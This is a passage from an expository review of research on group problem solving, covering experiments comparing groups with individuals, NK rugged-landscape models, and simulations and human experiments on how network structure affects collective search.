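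Groups scored higher than a random individual but slightly lower than the highest-scoring one at every level of complexity. They were as fast as the fastest individual on the most complex problems but slower on the simplest. They were less efficient than the individuals selected for comparison on simple problems, but more efficient than all of them on the most complex one.

The efficiency result mostly reflects speed, because average scores ranged only from about 95% to 85% of the maximum, while average times ranged from two minutes to six. The measure also counts elapsed time rather than total labour. Three people who spend six minutes on a problem use 18 minutes of labour, whereas a manager who gives it to one capable person uses only that person's time.

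Time stamps on every move showed that groups spent extra time exploring after they had found their best solution, and more time agreeing to submit. These delays stayed about the same at every level of complexity, while the time groups saved in reaching their best solution grew with complexity until it outweighed the delays. Groups also tried more solutions and ranged more widely, yet their best solutions were no better than those of the highest-scoring individuals. In about 14% of cases, groups did not submit the best solution they had found, compared with about 6% for those individuals. This is a clear example of process loss, and saving the best solution so far would remove some of it.

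Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues (2026), in *Better together?*, gave the same task to 85 people, mostly students, and let groups of three talk over video. The earlier pattern reversed, with groups averaging 100% of the maximum on easy problems against 94% for individuals, and 90% against 94% on harder ones, though the second difference was not quite statistically significant. This is weak evidence against the earlier result. The analysis treated the 42 people in groups as separate observations, although they formed only 14 groups. One member of each group also had to share a screen with the others, which probably prevented the parallel work that the original design allowed, and even the harder problems had only eight students and six rooms.

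### Twenty tasks at once

*The Task Space* (2026) used 20 tasks, each at three levels of complexity, because a single task cannot show whether complexity helps groups in general. The 1,231 participants worked alone or in groups of three or six. Groups beat a random member of a nominal group (the same number of people working alone) in 93% of the group conditions, but beat its best member in only 26%. Depending on the task, groups did anywhere from three times worse to 60% better than the best member.

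As complexity increased, groups' advantage over a random individual again grew in the room-assignment task but shrank in Whac-a-Mole. Complexity is therefore not a reliable guide to when a group helps, even when experimenters vary it carefully. *The cost of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration* (2020) compared pairs with individuals at classifying images, and used complexity in a different sense, to mean the specialist knowledge that an image required.

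Online raters scored each task on two dozen features, several taken from Laughlin and Ellis, and a statistical model used the ratings to predict the group advantage on five tasks that were not used to fit it. Whether a task had a demonstrably correct answer was the most useful predictor, ahead of how much creativity it needed and whether it had separable parts. Groups did very well at unscrambling words and poorly at moral dilemmas. They beat the best individual at constructing words from letters but not at writing advertisements, though both tasks call for invention. Anyone can check whether a word exists, while groups writing advertisements got caught up in discussing whether the result was appealing.

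These are correlations across 20 tasks, because nobody varied demonstrability while holding the rest of a task constant. Comparing groups with the best individual also favors groups on tasks where members' contributions simply add up. When the task was to think of ways to categorize foods, groups produced about 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual, but three people working alone might have produced more by pooling their lists.

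### Recognising a right answer

All these groups were fully connected, so a member with the right answer could tell everyone directly. In a sparser network, the answer has to pass through other people, each of whom must recognise it before passing it on. Suppose a person who hears a correct answer recognises it 80% of the time. In a fully connected group of five, each of the others has an 80% chance of ending up with it. In a chain of five with the solver at one end, the person at the far end ends up with it only about 41% of the time (0.8^4). In a wheel, if the solver is at the edge and the hub fails to recognise the answer, nobody else receives it. A person who copies an answer without the reasoning behind it can pass it on but can do little to convince the next person.

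Truth-supported wins also requires that two people with the same answer learn of each other or reach someone who hears from both. In a tree-shaped decomposition, a parent typically has only one answer to each sub-question and has to judge it without a second opinion.

None of this matters much when everyone can see a score for each solution. The superintendent's staff can see which schedule costs less without understanding how a colleague found it. Most computer models of networked search assume that such scores are available, so they apply better to problems with measurable solutions than to those whose solutions people have to argue about.

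## Models of search on rugged landscapes

To simulate search on a computer, researchers need problems that have a score for every solution and a landscape whose ruggedness they can adjust. Most use the NK landscape, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman developed in the 1980s to study evolution when the effect of one gene depends on others. Organisation researchers later replaced the genes with a company's decisions.

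### Building an NK landscape

An NK landscape has N choices, each with two options, 0 and 1, so there are 2^N solutions. Each choice i contributes a value C_i, which depends on the option taken for i and for K other choices. Those K + 1 choices have 2^(K+1) combinations of options. For each combination, the computer draws a value of C_i at random between 0 and 1 and then keeps it fixed. A solution's score is the mean of its contributions:

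score = (C_1 + C_2 + … + C_N) / N.

K can be any whole number from 0 to N − 1. In most studies, the computer randomly picks which K other choices each choice depends on.

Suppose a plant has to choose one of two machines, one of two shifts and one of two suppliers. It has eight possible plans, from 000 to 111, where the digits stand for machine, shift and supplier. If K = 0, each contribution depends on a single choice, so it has two possible values. For example, the machine might contribute 0.2 for option 0 and 0.9 for option 1, the shift 0.7 and 0.4, and the supplier 0.6 and 0.1. If K = 2, each contribution depends on all three choices, so it has eight possible values. The K = 2 values below come from Kauffman and Johnsen (1991), *Coevolution to the Edge of Chaos*.

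| Plan | Score, K = 0 | Contributions, K = 2 | Score, K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.50 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 001 | 0.33 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.50 |
| 010 | 0.40 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.43 |
| 011 | 0.23 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 | 0.83 |
| 101 | 0.57 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.40 |
| 110 | 0.63 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.63 |
| 111 | 0.47 | 0.7, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.70 |

With K = 0, the only peak is 100, and a searcher who changes one thing at a time and keeps every improvement will reach it from any starting point.

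With K = 2, suppose the searcher starts at 001, which scores 0.50. Changing the machine gives 0.40, changing the supplier gives 0.47 and changing the shift gives 0.53, so the searcher changes the shift and moves to 011. From there the only improvement is to change the machine, which leads to 111, which scores 0.70. All three neighbours of 111 score less, so the search stops. The best plan, 100, scores 0.83 and is two changes away, but the searcher would have to accept a drop to 0.63 to get there. A searcher who starts at 000 can end up on either peak, depending on which change they try first.

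### Counting the peaks

When K = N − 1, changing any choice replaces all N contributions with unrelated values, so a solution's score carries no information about its neighbours' scores. A solution and its N neighbours are then N + 1 independent draws, each equally likely to be the highest. The chance that a given solution is a local optimum is 1/(N + 1), as Altenberg (1997), in *NK Fitness Landscapes*, notes, so the expected number of local optima is

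2^N / (N + 1).

For N = 3 this gives two, the number in the table. For N = 10 it gives 1,024/11, or about 93.

For values of K in between, researchers usually count peaks by computer. In *A Study of NK Landscapes' Basins and Local Optima Networks*, Ochoa, Tomassini and colleagues (2008) did this for N = 18, which gives 262,144 solutions. They found an average of 50 peaks at K = 2, 330 at K = 4, 2,093 at K = 8 and 13,795 at K = 17. The formula predicts 13,797 for K = 17.

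Climbs also get shorter as K rises. With K = 0, a searcher needs N/2 improvements on average to reach the top. With K = N − 1, Kauffman and Johnsen estimate that it takes about the natural logarithm of N, which is two or three steps for ten choices and nine for ten thousand. As N grows, the score of a typical peak on these fully random landscapes also falls towards 0.5, the average for all solutions. A searcher on a very large problem of this kind therefore soon gets stuck at a solution hardly better than a random one.

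### Why slow learners help the group

March's 1991 article on the trade-off between exploration and exploitation also contains a simulation of a group that gets stuck, but on a problem with only one peak. Reality in this model consists of 30 yes-or-no facts. Each of 50 people starts with a right belief, a wrong belief or no belief about each fact, with equal probability. The organisation also has a "code", a set of official beliefs that starts blank.

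In each round, a person who disagrees with the code about a fact adopts the code's belief with probability p1. The code also moves towards the majority view of the people who are right about more facts than it is. If k more of these people disagree with the code on a fact than agree with it, the code changes with probability 1 − (1 − p2)^k, which is 0.875 when p2 = 0.5 and k = 3. Nobody can check a fact directly, and people learn from each other only through the code.

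Eventually everyone agrees with the code and learning stops. Groups of fast learners reached agreement sooner but ended up knowing less. The most accurate groups by far combined people who learned slowly from the code with a code that learned quickly from them. The code is usually more accurate than the average person, so adopting its beliefs tends to help the individual. But they may give up a correct belief that the code lacks, and the code can learn only from people who still disagree with it.

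For any given average learning rate, a mixture of fast and slow learners ended up knowing more than a group who all learned at that rate. Before the group converged, the slow learners contributed most of the new knowledge while the fast learners gained most from it, so individuals had little reason to choose to learn slowly.

Replacing people can have a similar effect. Newcomers in the model knew less on average than the people they replaced, but what they knew was less likely to be in the code already. Moderate turnover improved the code when people learned quickly and made it worse when they learned slowly. In another version, each fact had a 2% chance of reversing in every round. With fixed membership, the code's accuracy rose at first and then fell to chance, because once everyone agreed, the group could not respond to change. Replacing about a tenth of the members each round prevented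 the decline.

Each fact counts separately towards accuracy, so this is a K = 0 problem. Anyone who could change one belief at a time and see the effect on their accuracy would get all 30 right. The group gets stuck because its members come to agree, so the case for slow learning depends on people being unable to test their beliefs, not on the landscape being rugged. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, a later extension of the model, stresses the more hopeful implication that a well-organised group can learn in situations where its members could learn nothing alone.

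### Companies as sets of choices

*Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes* (Levinthal, 1997) introduced rugged landscapes to the study of organisations. In its model, a company is a string of attributes whose effects on performance depend on one another, and it adapts by making small changes. Companies that start in different places climb different peaks, so a company's founding form has a lasting effect even if all companies face the same conditions.

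When conditions change, old peaks may disappear. Levinthal found that tightly coupled organisations often failed in changing environments, and that the survivors tended to be those that managed a successful "reorientation". Loosely coupled organisations depended less on such overhauls because they could adapt in small steps.

Most early studies of this kind varied K and assigned dependences at random. *Patterned Interactions in Complex Systems* (Rivkin and Siggelkow, 2007) instead kept the number of dependences fixed and compared ten patterns, several taken from studies of real products and companies. The table shows four of these patterns with 12 choices and 24 dependences, equivalent to K = 2. The last two columns are in percentage points of the best possible score.

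| Pattern of dependence | Average number of peaks | One-change searchers that reach the best solution | Gain from also trying two changes at once | Lead of independent departments over a hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few choices affect all the others | 3.4 | 56.4% | 2.3 | −0.1 |
| Random | 10.7 | 29.4% | 3.2 | −0.7 |
| Separate blocks of three choices | 14.9 | 28.9% | 5.7 | −0.1 |
| A few choices depend on all the others | 129.0 | 3.3% | 6.8 | +3.2 |

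In the first pattern, nine choices have no effect on any other choice's contribution. Once a company has settled the three core choices, it can set these nine one at a time, so there can be at most eight peaks, one for each combination of the core choices. The last pattern reverses the dependences. Nine choices contribute the same amount regardless of the others, and on their own they would form a smooth slope. But almost any change also gives the three sensitive choices new random contributions, and the resulting jumps create peaks all over the slope.

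The value of exploring therefore depends on which choices affect which, as well as on the number of dependencies. But the gains in the table don't account for the cost of exploring, because the simulated companies paid nothing extra to try two changes at once.

### Dividing the choices among departments

Rivkin and Siggelkow also divided the 12 choices between two departments of six. Each department's manager looked for changes that would raise the total contribution of their own six choices, assuming the other department stayed the same. In the decentralised company, both managers made their preferred changes. In the hierarchical one, they proposed their changes to a chief executive, who chose the combination (neither change, either one, or both) that was best for the whole company. This hierarchy is a small tree with the chief executive as the parent.

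If no dependence crosses between departments, the company's score is the sum of two separate parts, divided by N. A change that improves one part cannot harm the other, so the managers do not need to coordinate. When the dependences formed separate blocks of three, each department contained two whole blocks, so the choice between the two kinds of company made almost no difference.

A problem like this can be easy to divide even though it has many peaks. Each block of three choices is a small K = N − 1 landscape with two peaks on average. Any combination of one peak from each block is a peak of the whole landscape, so four blocks give an average of 2^4 = 16 peaks, close to the 14.9 in the table. Someone who changes one choice at a time will probably get stuck on a peak that isn't the highest. Someone who knows where the blocks are can find the best solution by trying all eight combinations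 in each block, which takes 32 trials instead of 4,096.

Problems arise when each department's choice affects the other's contribution. Suppose a plant's production manager decides whether to run the presses in the morning or the afternoon, and its maintenance manager decides when the technicians come. Production contributes 0.9 if the technicians are there while the presses run and 0.3 if they are not. Maintenance contributes 0.3 if the presses are running when the technicians come and 0.5 if they are idle. The plant's score is the average of the two contributions, which is 0.6 if the managers choose the same time and 0.4 if they choose different times.

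If they start at the same time, the maintenance manager moves to the other half of the day and the plant's score falls to 0.4. The production manager follows, and the maintenance manager moves again. Each move improves the manager's own department's result but undoes the other's gain, so the plant never settles. *Organizing to Strategize in the Face of Interactions* (Rivkin and Siggelkow, 2006) describes the same danger for managers left entirely to themselves. A chief executive who compared whole plans would reject the maintenance manager's first move.

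However, a hierarchy that rejects any change that would lower the total score cannot leave the peak it is climbing. When departments act independently, conflicts between their choices sometimes lower the total score and move the company off a poor peak. In the 2007 simulations, the hierarchy did slightly better on random patterns of dependence at K = 2, while independent departments led by 1.3 points at K = 6. When a few choices depended on all the others, independent departments were already ahead at K = 1. Across all the patterns and values of K, the correlation between the number of peaks and the advantage of independent departments was 0.92.

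Siggelkow and Levinthal (2003), in *Temporarily Divide to Conquer*, tried to get both benefits by changing the structure over time. With dependences throughout the company, long-term performance was best when two divisions searched independently at first and then came under joint control. Performance suffered during the independent phase, and the best length for that phase tended to grow with the number of dependences. Even when a problem divided perfectly into modules, a temporary division that deliberately cut across them could help by moving each module off its own low peaks, especially when the modules were internally complex.

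The 2006 article gives two possible real examples. The broker Schwab began its online business as a separate subsidiary and later merged it with the rest of the company, and Toyota keeps overlaps between vehicle development teams even though it could separate their work. Levinthal and Warglien (1999), in *Landscape Design*, similarly argue that cross-functional teams explore more combinations but may be harder to coordinate. The Schwab and Toyota cases fit the simulations but are weak evidence for them, since nobody knows how either company would have done with a different structure.

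### How much depends on random landscapes

The risks of getting stuck on a low peak and of departments undoing each other's work come from the structure of the problem, so they can arise without random scores. But the number and height of the peaks, and the value of K at which independence overtakes hierarchy, come from how the computer draws the scores.

Rivkin and Siggelkow made their landscapes more realistic by using dependence maps of two actual design projects. A car's brake system with 13 elements gave 61 peaks on average, compared with 53 for a random pattern with slightly more dependences. A Kodak cartridge project gave 58, also compared with 53. Real patterns may therefore be a little more rugged than random ones, but the scores were still random draws. Changing one choice gave every choice that depended on it an entirely new contribution, which Rivkin and Siggelkow call an extreme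 assumption. In a real brake system, a slightly larger piston usually changes what the other parts need to do, but some of what was known about them still holds.

Kauffman and Levin (1987), in *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes*, treated the fully random landscape as a baseline and noted that most landscapes are correlated, meaning that neighbouring solutions tend to have similar scores.

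People may also know more about a problem than a simulated searcher does. If the choices form a ring and each depends only on its nearest neighbours, Altenberg reports a method that finds the best solution in a number of steps proportional to 2^K × N. It works along the ring and, for each setting of the last few choices, keeps only the best way to settle the earlier ones. For 20 choices and K = 2, 2^K × N is 80, while there are more than a million possible solutions. If the dependences are random and K is 2 or more, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Yet the two kinds of landscape are about equally difficult for step-by-step search. The number of peaks is therefore a poor guide to difficulty for anyone who can use the pattern of dependences. Computer scientists measure this structure by treewidth, and Herbert Simon described it as near-decomposability.

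In *Mendelian explorations*, Marengo, Settepanella and Valente (2023) found that after a change that made a solution worse, one further change was more likely to lead to something better than the starting point when the choices depended more on one another. Searchers who occasionally accepted a worse solution did better in the long run when choices were highly interdependent, and worse when they were independent. But the simulated searchers learned only the score of a failed attempt, whereas an engineer whose prototype overheats can often see which part caused it and change that part next. Real teams may therefore need less blind exploration than the model suggests.

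Good solutions may also lie close together. Ochoa and colleagues note that in NK landscapes, route planning and factory scheduling, researchers have found that local optima are much closer to the best solution, and to one another, than random solutions are. In the 12-choice landscapes with random dependences, 19% of all solutions were within four changes of the best peak, compared with 30% of peaks at K = 2 and 21% at K = 4. Clustering matters for networks because a searcher who copies a good solution also moves to its part of the landscape. If the best peak is probably nearby, a group that converges early loses less than if peaks were scattered at random. Simulations of networks on NK landscapes, such as those of David Lazer and Allan Friedman, could therefore overstate the harm from rapid copying for problems whose good solutions cluster more tightly than in NK landscapes.

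## Simulations of networked search

In *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007), David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated many searchers who explore the same NK landscape and can copy one another. Their model takes only a few lines to describe, and later simulations mostly change one or two of its rules.

### A hundred agents who copy the best

The model has 100 agents, which here means simple programmed searchers. The landscape has N = 20 choices and K = 5, so there are about a million possible solutions. Each agent starts with a random solution and keeps the same neighbours throughout. In every round, an agent follows three steps:

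1. Look at the neighbours' solutions and scores.
2. If the best neighbour has a higher score, copy that neighbour's whole solution.
3. Otherwise, change one randomly chosen choice and keep the change only if the score rises.

In Lazer and Friedman's simulation, an agent never experiments in a round when a neighbour has a higher score. They compared a line, a fully connected network, random networks of different densities, and "small-world" networks, which have mostly local ties and a few long shortcuts. They measured performance by the agents' average score.

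On a landscape with one peak (K = 0), agents reach the top in every network, and they reach it sooner in more efficient ones. A lone agent with ten of its 20 choices wrong needs about 59 rounds on average to correct them [20 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10)], because it tests only one randomly chosen choice per round. If 100 fully connected agents all hold that solution, they will almost certainly test every correction in a single round, and everyone can copy the best result in the next. Copying therefore lets them make all ten corrections in about 20 rounds at most.

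On the rugged landscape, the fully connected network performed best in the short run, moderately connected networks over intermediate periods, and the line in the long run. A better solution can travel only one tie per round, so it may take 99 rounds to get from one end of the line to the other, compared with one round in the fully connected network.

The published scores exaggerate these differences. Lazer and Friedman divided each score by the best possible one and raised the result to the eighth power, to separate very good solutions from mediocre ones. A solution with a score of 95% of the maximum is then reported as 0.66, and one with 90% as 0.43. Several later models use the same scale. A network that looks much worse on a plot may be only a few per cent worse in the original units, which may or may not matter for a real problem.

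### How copying removes the best starting point

The three-choice plant with K = 2 is small enough to work through by hand. Its best plan, 100, scores 0.83, and its other peak, 111, scores 0.70. Suppose planner A starts with 011 (0.53), B with 010 (0.43) and C with 000 (0.47). C's plan is only the second best of the three, but it is one change away from 100.

If all three can see each other, B and C copy A's plan in the first round. The only improvement from 011 leads to 111, so the whole group ends up with 0.70. If they sit on a line in the order A, B, C, C sees only B's plan, which is worse than C's own, so C tries a change. One time in three, C changes the machine and arrives at 100. B copies it in the next round and A in the round after that. The group therefore finds the best plan a third of the time when arranged in a line, but never when fully connected.

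With 100 fully connected agents, everyone copies the best solution in the first round, and the other 99 starting points are lost. Each agent then tests one of the same 20 changes, and the chance that at least one agent tests any particular change is 99.4% (1 − 0.95^100). The group therefore accomplishes about as much as one searcher who tries all 20. Copying still raises the copier's score, so no agent has a reason to stop copying, much as individuals in March's model had little reason to learn slowly.

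Researchers still build on this rule. In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026), simulated scientists on an NK landscape adopt the strategy of their most successful neighbour if it would improve their own score.

### Semi-isolated groups

Few organisations arrange people in a line, but many have departments, which also slow the spread of solutions. *Exploration and Exploitation in Complex Networks* (Fang, Lee and Schilling, 2006) replaces the official code in March's model with direct ties between people. Each person starts with ties to the six others in a group of seven. The simulation then redirects a chosen share of all ties at random, which creates links between groups.

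The simulation has 100 yes-or-no facts, grouped in blocks of five. A person earns five points for a block only if all five beliefs in it are right. In each round, people look at their higher-scoring neighbours and, for each fact, adopt the majority belief among them with probability 0.3, but they never test changes independently.

The organisation learned the most in the long run when the simulation redirected about 10% of the ties. Redirecting more ties sped up learning but lowered the final score. A complete network, in which everyone had a tie to everyone else, finished with an average of 36.7 out of 100. Groups with no links between them kept their variety for longest but finished close to zero, because a good belief in one group could never reach another.

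The low score of the isolated groups depends heavily on the rule that people can only learn from others. Each belief starts right, wrong or blank with equal probability, so a person has a 1 in 243 chance of having all five beliefs in a given block right. That gives an average starting score of about 0.4 out of 100 and leaves a group of seven with almost nothing worth copying. People who can search for themselves would not face the same limit.

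The published version, *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation Through Structural Design* (2010), again found that a moderate number of links between groups was best across a wide range of problem complexity, staff turnover and environmental change.

### Scientists who share their results

Agents can also share evidence about which solution is better. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Zollman considered researchers choosing between an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that may be better or worse. Only trying the new treatment produces evidence about it, so if everyone gives it up, the community can never correct a mistake.

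Suppose four researchers put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. The last two try it. The treatment is better, but both get results that would be 1.5 times as likely if it were worse. When all four share their results, even the most optimistic researcher's probability falls from 0.66 to 0.46, and nobody tries the treatment again. If that researcher had seen only their own result, their probability would have been about 0.56 and they would have continued the trials. In this example, two misleading results occur together 16% of the time.

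Zollman adapted the model from the economists Bala and Goyal. They had shown that, under mild assumptions, learners on an infinitely long line always reach the right conclusion, but may not if everyone can also observe the same few people, a "royal family". Zollman compared small communities arranged in a ring, in a ring with one member who had a tie to everyone, and in a complete network. (Zollman calls the second network a wheel, but unlike Leavitt's wheel it keeps the ties around the rim.) In 10,000 runs for each community size, the ring was the most likely to settle on the better treatment and the complete network the least likely. The complete network was the fastest and the ring the slowest.

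Zollman then tested every possible network of up to six researchers. Among networks of six, success rates ranged from roughly 80% to 90%, and average times to success from a few hundred rounds to more than a thousand. The share of possible ties present predicted success better than any other common measure. How unequally the ties were distributed made no difference, so the harm in the "royal family" case came from the extra ties rather than from centralisation. Four of the five most reliable networks were trees, although their ties carried experimental results, not sub-questions and answers.

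These results depend on how hard it is to tell the treatments apart. The old treatment works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. Even a trial of the new treatment with 1,000 patients would give fewer than 500 successes about 46% of the time. If the new treatment worked 55% of the time, that would happen less than 0.1% of the time.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the model with success rates for the new treatment from 0.501 to 0.7, batches of one to 6,000 trials, and communities of four to 100 researchers. Fewer ties made a community more reliable only when there were few researchers, small batches of data and a small difference between the treatments. Otherwise, fewer ties only slowed learning. These results contradict Zollman's claim that the ranking of the three networks stayed the same for any setting of the parameters.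 They also suggest that collecting more data before anyone gives up on a treatment would improve reliability with fewer drawbacks than restricting communication.

In a later version of the model, Zollman found that researchers who started with more extreme beliefs could also keep a community from settling too early. Sparse networks are therefore one of several ways to keep opinions diverse for a while.

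### Copying the most common solution

Lazer and Friedman's agents always copy the best solution they can see. In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) changed this rule to explain why people in Mason and Watts's experiment had performed better in efficient networks.

Their model has 100 agents on landscapes with N = 15. In each round, an agent looks at three randomly chosen neighbours. It considers the highest-scoring of their solutions under the "best member" rule, or the most common one under "conformity". It adopts that solution only if doing so would raise its own score, and otherwise tries one change to its current solution. Under conformity, it also tries a change of its own if all three neighbours have different solutions.

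Barkoczi and Galesic ran this simulation on ten networks for 200 rounds with K = 7. Each agent had 19 neighbours, except in the fully connected network, where it had 99. They compared average performance with each network's diameter, the number of links separating the two most distant agents. When agents copied the best member, performance rose with diameter (a correlation of +0.83), so networks that spread information more slowly did better. Under conformity, performance fell with diameter (−0.77). Each correlation is based on only ten networks, several with the same diameter, so the opposite signs are more informative than the exact sizes.

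The conformity rule itself delays copying. With 32,768 possible solutions, three randomly chosen agents almost always have different ones at the start, so everyone searches alone. Copying becomes common only after several agents have reached the same solution. By then the group has explored much more of the landscape, and a fast network helps spread what it has found. If agents instead copy the best member from the first round onward, the delay has to come from a slower network.

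Conformity with samples of three produced the best long-run results and beat the best-member rule in every network, although the best-member rule was ahead early on. Samples of nine did worse than samples of three under both rules, because agents that saw fewer solutions searched for longer. On the landscape with one peak, agents eventually reached the top under every rule, and did so fastest under the best-member rule.

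This version of conformity is safer than following a crowd because agents can see the scores and reject a popular solution that is worse than their own.

### Copying part of a solution

Campbell, Izquierdo and Goldstone (2022), in *Partial copying and the role of diversity in social learning performance*, kept the rule that agents copy better solutions but changed how much they copy. In each round, each of 100 agents looks at one random neighbour. If that neighbour has a higher score, a full copier copies all 15 of its choices, while a partial copier copies each choice with 50% probability. The partial copier keeps the resulting mixture even if it is worse than both agents' previous solutions, so copying can move it off a low peak.

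The simulation compared a ring, in which each agent sees two neighbours, with a fully connected network at every value of K from 0 to 14. All groups found the best solution at K = 0. On rugged landscapes, partial copiers finished with higher scores than full copiers in both networks, and the difference grew with K.

For full copiers, the ring did better than the fully connected network, as in Lazer and Friedman's model. For partial copiers, the network mattered much less. The ring's advantage largely disappeared between K = 4 and K = 7, and the fully connected network did better when K was above 10. Mixing two very different solutions often produces something new, and agents who can copy from anyone are more likely to find a solution very different from their own. Neighbours on a ring gradually develop similar solutions, so mixing them produces less change.

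In simulations that ran for 2,500 rounds, partial copiers at K = 6 improved more slowly than full copiers at first but overtook them later. A group that has to stop early could therefore do better with full copying.

Some of the gain from partial copying may come from disturbing solutions that have stopped improving, as well as from combining good parts. In another test, agents copied a fixed number of choices and set the rest at random. In the fully connected network, this did worse than ordinary mixing when agents copied one to four choices but better when they copied five to 13. Too much disturbance lowered performance. Groups performed best when they kept a moderate variety of solutions, and the best amount of variety increased with K.

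### Independent searchers and collaborators

All these studies compare one network with another. *Copy or collaborate?* added a group of agents who search alone. On rugged landscapes, the best solution found by groups that only copied was worse than the best found by the independent searchers. The same is probably true in some of the earlier models, where the best-performing networks may only have limited the damage from copying.

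Suppose 5% of starting points lead to the highest peak. At least one of 16 independent climbers then reaches it with probability 1 − 0.95^16, or about 56%. A group that gathers at one starting point before climbing gives up most of those chances. Copying did raise the average score, because agents who had done badly could catch up. The best score matters more for an engineering team, which needs only one good design, while the average matters more for a bee colony, which gains little if a single bee finds plenty of food and the rest find none.

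A group can search independently and still share the best solution if someone can compare all the solutions at the end. The superintendent could ask 16 people for separate schedules, pick the cheapest and tell everyone to use it. Copying during the search is then harder to justify, unless the search has to be quick or the work of 16 people costs too much.

The model also lets agents collaborate. Its 16 agents search a grid of 100 by 100 solutions, where each agent and each cell has one of 100 skill types. An agent can always see the eight cells next to it, and cells up to six units away that match its own skill. When it collaborates, it also sees the cells near it that match its neighbours' skills, and it moves to the best cell in view.

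Extra ties help here because they let an agent see more of the cells around it. An agent that is not near the edge has 104 cells within six units, not counting the eight adjacent ones. With 100 skill types, it can see about one of these cells on its own. It can see about three in the middle of a line, where it has two neighbours to ask, and about 15 in a fully connected group. If all 16 agents had the same skill, asking a neighbour would reveal nothing new in any network.

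The line network did better than the fully connected network on both the best and the average score when agents only copied, but worse on both when they only collaborated. Groups got the benefits of both activities if they collaborated first and copied later. In runs of ten rounds, the fully connected network did better than the line whenever agents collaborated for at least one round before they started to copy.

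In the main version of the model, an agent can consult 15 neighbours without penalty, which favours dense networks. When agents could consult only a limited number of neighbours in one step, the benefits of dense networks and frequent collaboration shrank, but the main result held. The model also distributes skills at random, so a neighbour's skill is as likely to be useful as the agent's own. In real teams, specialists' skills overlap, and the team usually knows something about which skills a problem needs.

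### Difficulty and the cost of trying

*Problem Complexity in Parallel Problem Solving* (2014) compared the probability that line networks and fully connected networks would find the shortest route through a set of cities, a task known as the travelling salesman problem. Network structure mattered most at intermediate numbers of cities and had little effect on very easy or very hard problems.

This is partly due to the measure. Nearly every group finds the best route when there are few cities, and almost none does when there are very many, so success rates can differ little in either case. Average scores can still differ between two groups that both miss the best solution. Campbell and colleagues used average scores and found that the ring kept its advantage under full copying as landscapes became more rugged.

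Most of these simulations also ignore how many trials the agents use. If 100 agents run the same test at once, they use one round but 100 trials. *Influence of network topology on cooperative problem-solving systems* (2015) instead counted the trials a group needed to find the best solution. Fairly small, fully connected groups needed the fewest. Beyond a certain size, imitation made the agents too alike, and they repeated each other's work. The more often agents imitated, the smaller the best group size was. An organisation that pays for every attempt may therefore gain more from reducing the number of workers than from removing ties between them.

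The table lists the assumptions that decide whether fewer or more ties help.

| Assumption | Fewer ties do better when | More ties do better when |
|---|---|---|
| Copying rule | Agents copy the best solution they see (Lazer and Friedman; Barkoczi and Galesic) | Agents copy the most common solution in a small sample (Barkoczi and Galesic), or contribute different skills instead of copying (*Copy or collaborate?*) |
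| Time horizon | The group can search for many rounds (Lazer and Friedman) | The group needs a good solution quickly (Lazer and Friedman) |
| Copying accuracy | Agents copy whole solutions exactly (Campbell and colleagues) | Agents copy about half of a solution and K is above 10; between K = 4 and K = 7 the network hardly matters (Campbell and colleagues) |
| Ruggedness | There are many peaks and agents copy the best solution in full (Lazer and Friedman; Campbell and colleagues) | There is one peak, where extra ties only save time (Lazer and Friedman) |
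| Cost of trying | Trials are free and only the final score counts (Lazer and Friedman) | Every trial counts and the group is fairly small (*Influence of network topology on cooperative problem-solving systems*) |

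## Experiments with people searching on networks

Lazer and Friedman's simulation predicts that on a rugged landscape, a group whose network spreads information slowly will end up with better solutions than a well-connected group. Three experiments with people bear directly on this prediction, and their results all differed.

### Guessing numbers

Winter Mason, Andy Jones and Robert Goldstone published the first of these experiments, *Propagation of Innovations in Networked Groups*, in 2008. Players guessed a number between 0 and 100, and a hidden curve determined the score for each number. After every round, players saw their own score and their neighbours' guesses and scores. Some groups were fully connected, while others formed a ring, a random network or a small-world network. The experimenters looked at how quickly the players' guesses converged on the highest point of the curve.

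The best network depended on the curve. Fully connected groups were quickest when the curve had a single peak, and small-world groups did best when it had several peaks of different heights. The ring did best on a third curve, which had a broad hill that was easy to find and a higher but very narrow peak elsewhere. These results broadly fit the simulations.

Searching a number line is a small problem, however. A group of ten makes 150 guesses in 15 rounds, enough to try every whole number from 0 to 100, so if the group misses the narrow peak, its members have bunched their guesses together. On a larger problem, no group can try every option, so following a neighbour to a promising region may be more useful.

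### Wildcat Wells

Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, used a larger problem and ran 256 experiments over the web with groups of 16. In their game, Wildcat Wells, players drill for oil. In each of 15 rounds, a player picks a point on a map and learns its score, up to 100 points. The player also sees where three network neighbours drilled and how they scored. Scores across the map form one highest peak among many lower, irregular hills. Players tried to earn as many points as possible over all 15 rounds.

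Mason and Watts compared eight networks in which every player had three ties. Average path length ranged from 2.20 to 3.87 across the networks. This design isolates the effect of path length better than Lazer and Friedman's comparison of a line with a fully connected network, because those two networks also differ greatly in their number of ties.

Groups in networks with shorter paths earned more, contrary to the simulation's result. Mason and Watts attributed the difference to the simulation's copying rule. Unlike the simulated agents, the human players copied only some of the time, and not exactly. They thought this left the group with enough variety for the fast spread of information to help more than it hurt.

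He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026), in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, later measured how often people copied their neighbours in 232 of the human games, which they used as a benchmark for language models playing the same game. They counted a choice as copying if it fell within three cells, on a 101 by 101 grid, of a point that any neighbour had chosen in the previous round. By this measure, people copied in 54% of their choices after the first round, compared with less than 1% for a program that chose at random.

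The 54% probably overstates how often people followed someone. If a neighbour moves to a player's well and the player stays there in the next round, the measure counts the player as copying too. The other 46% probably includes some players who were drilling again at a spot they had found themselves, rather than exploring.

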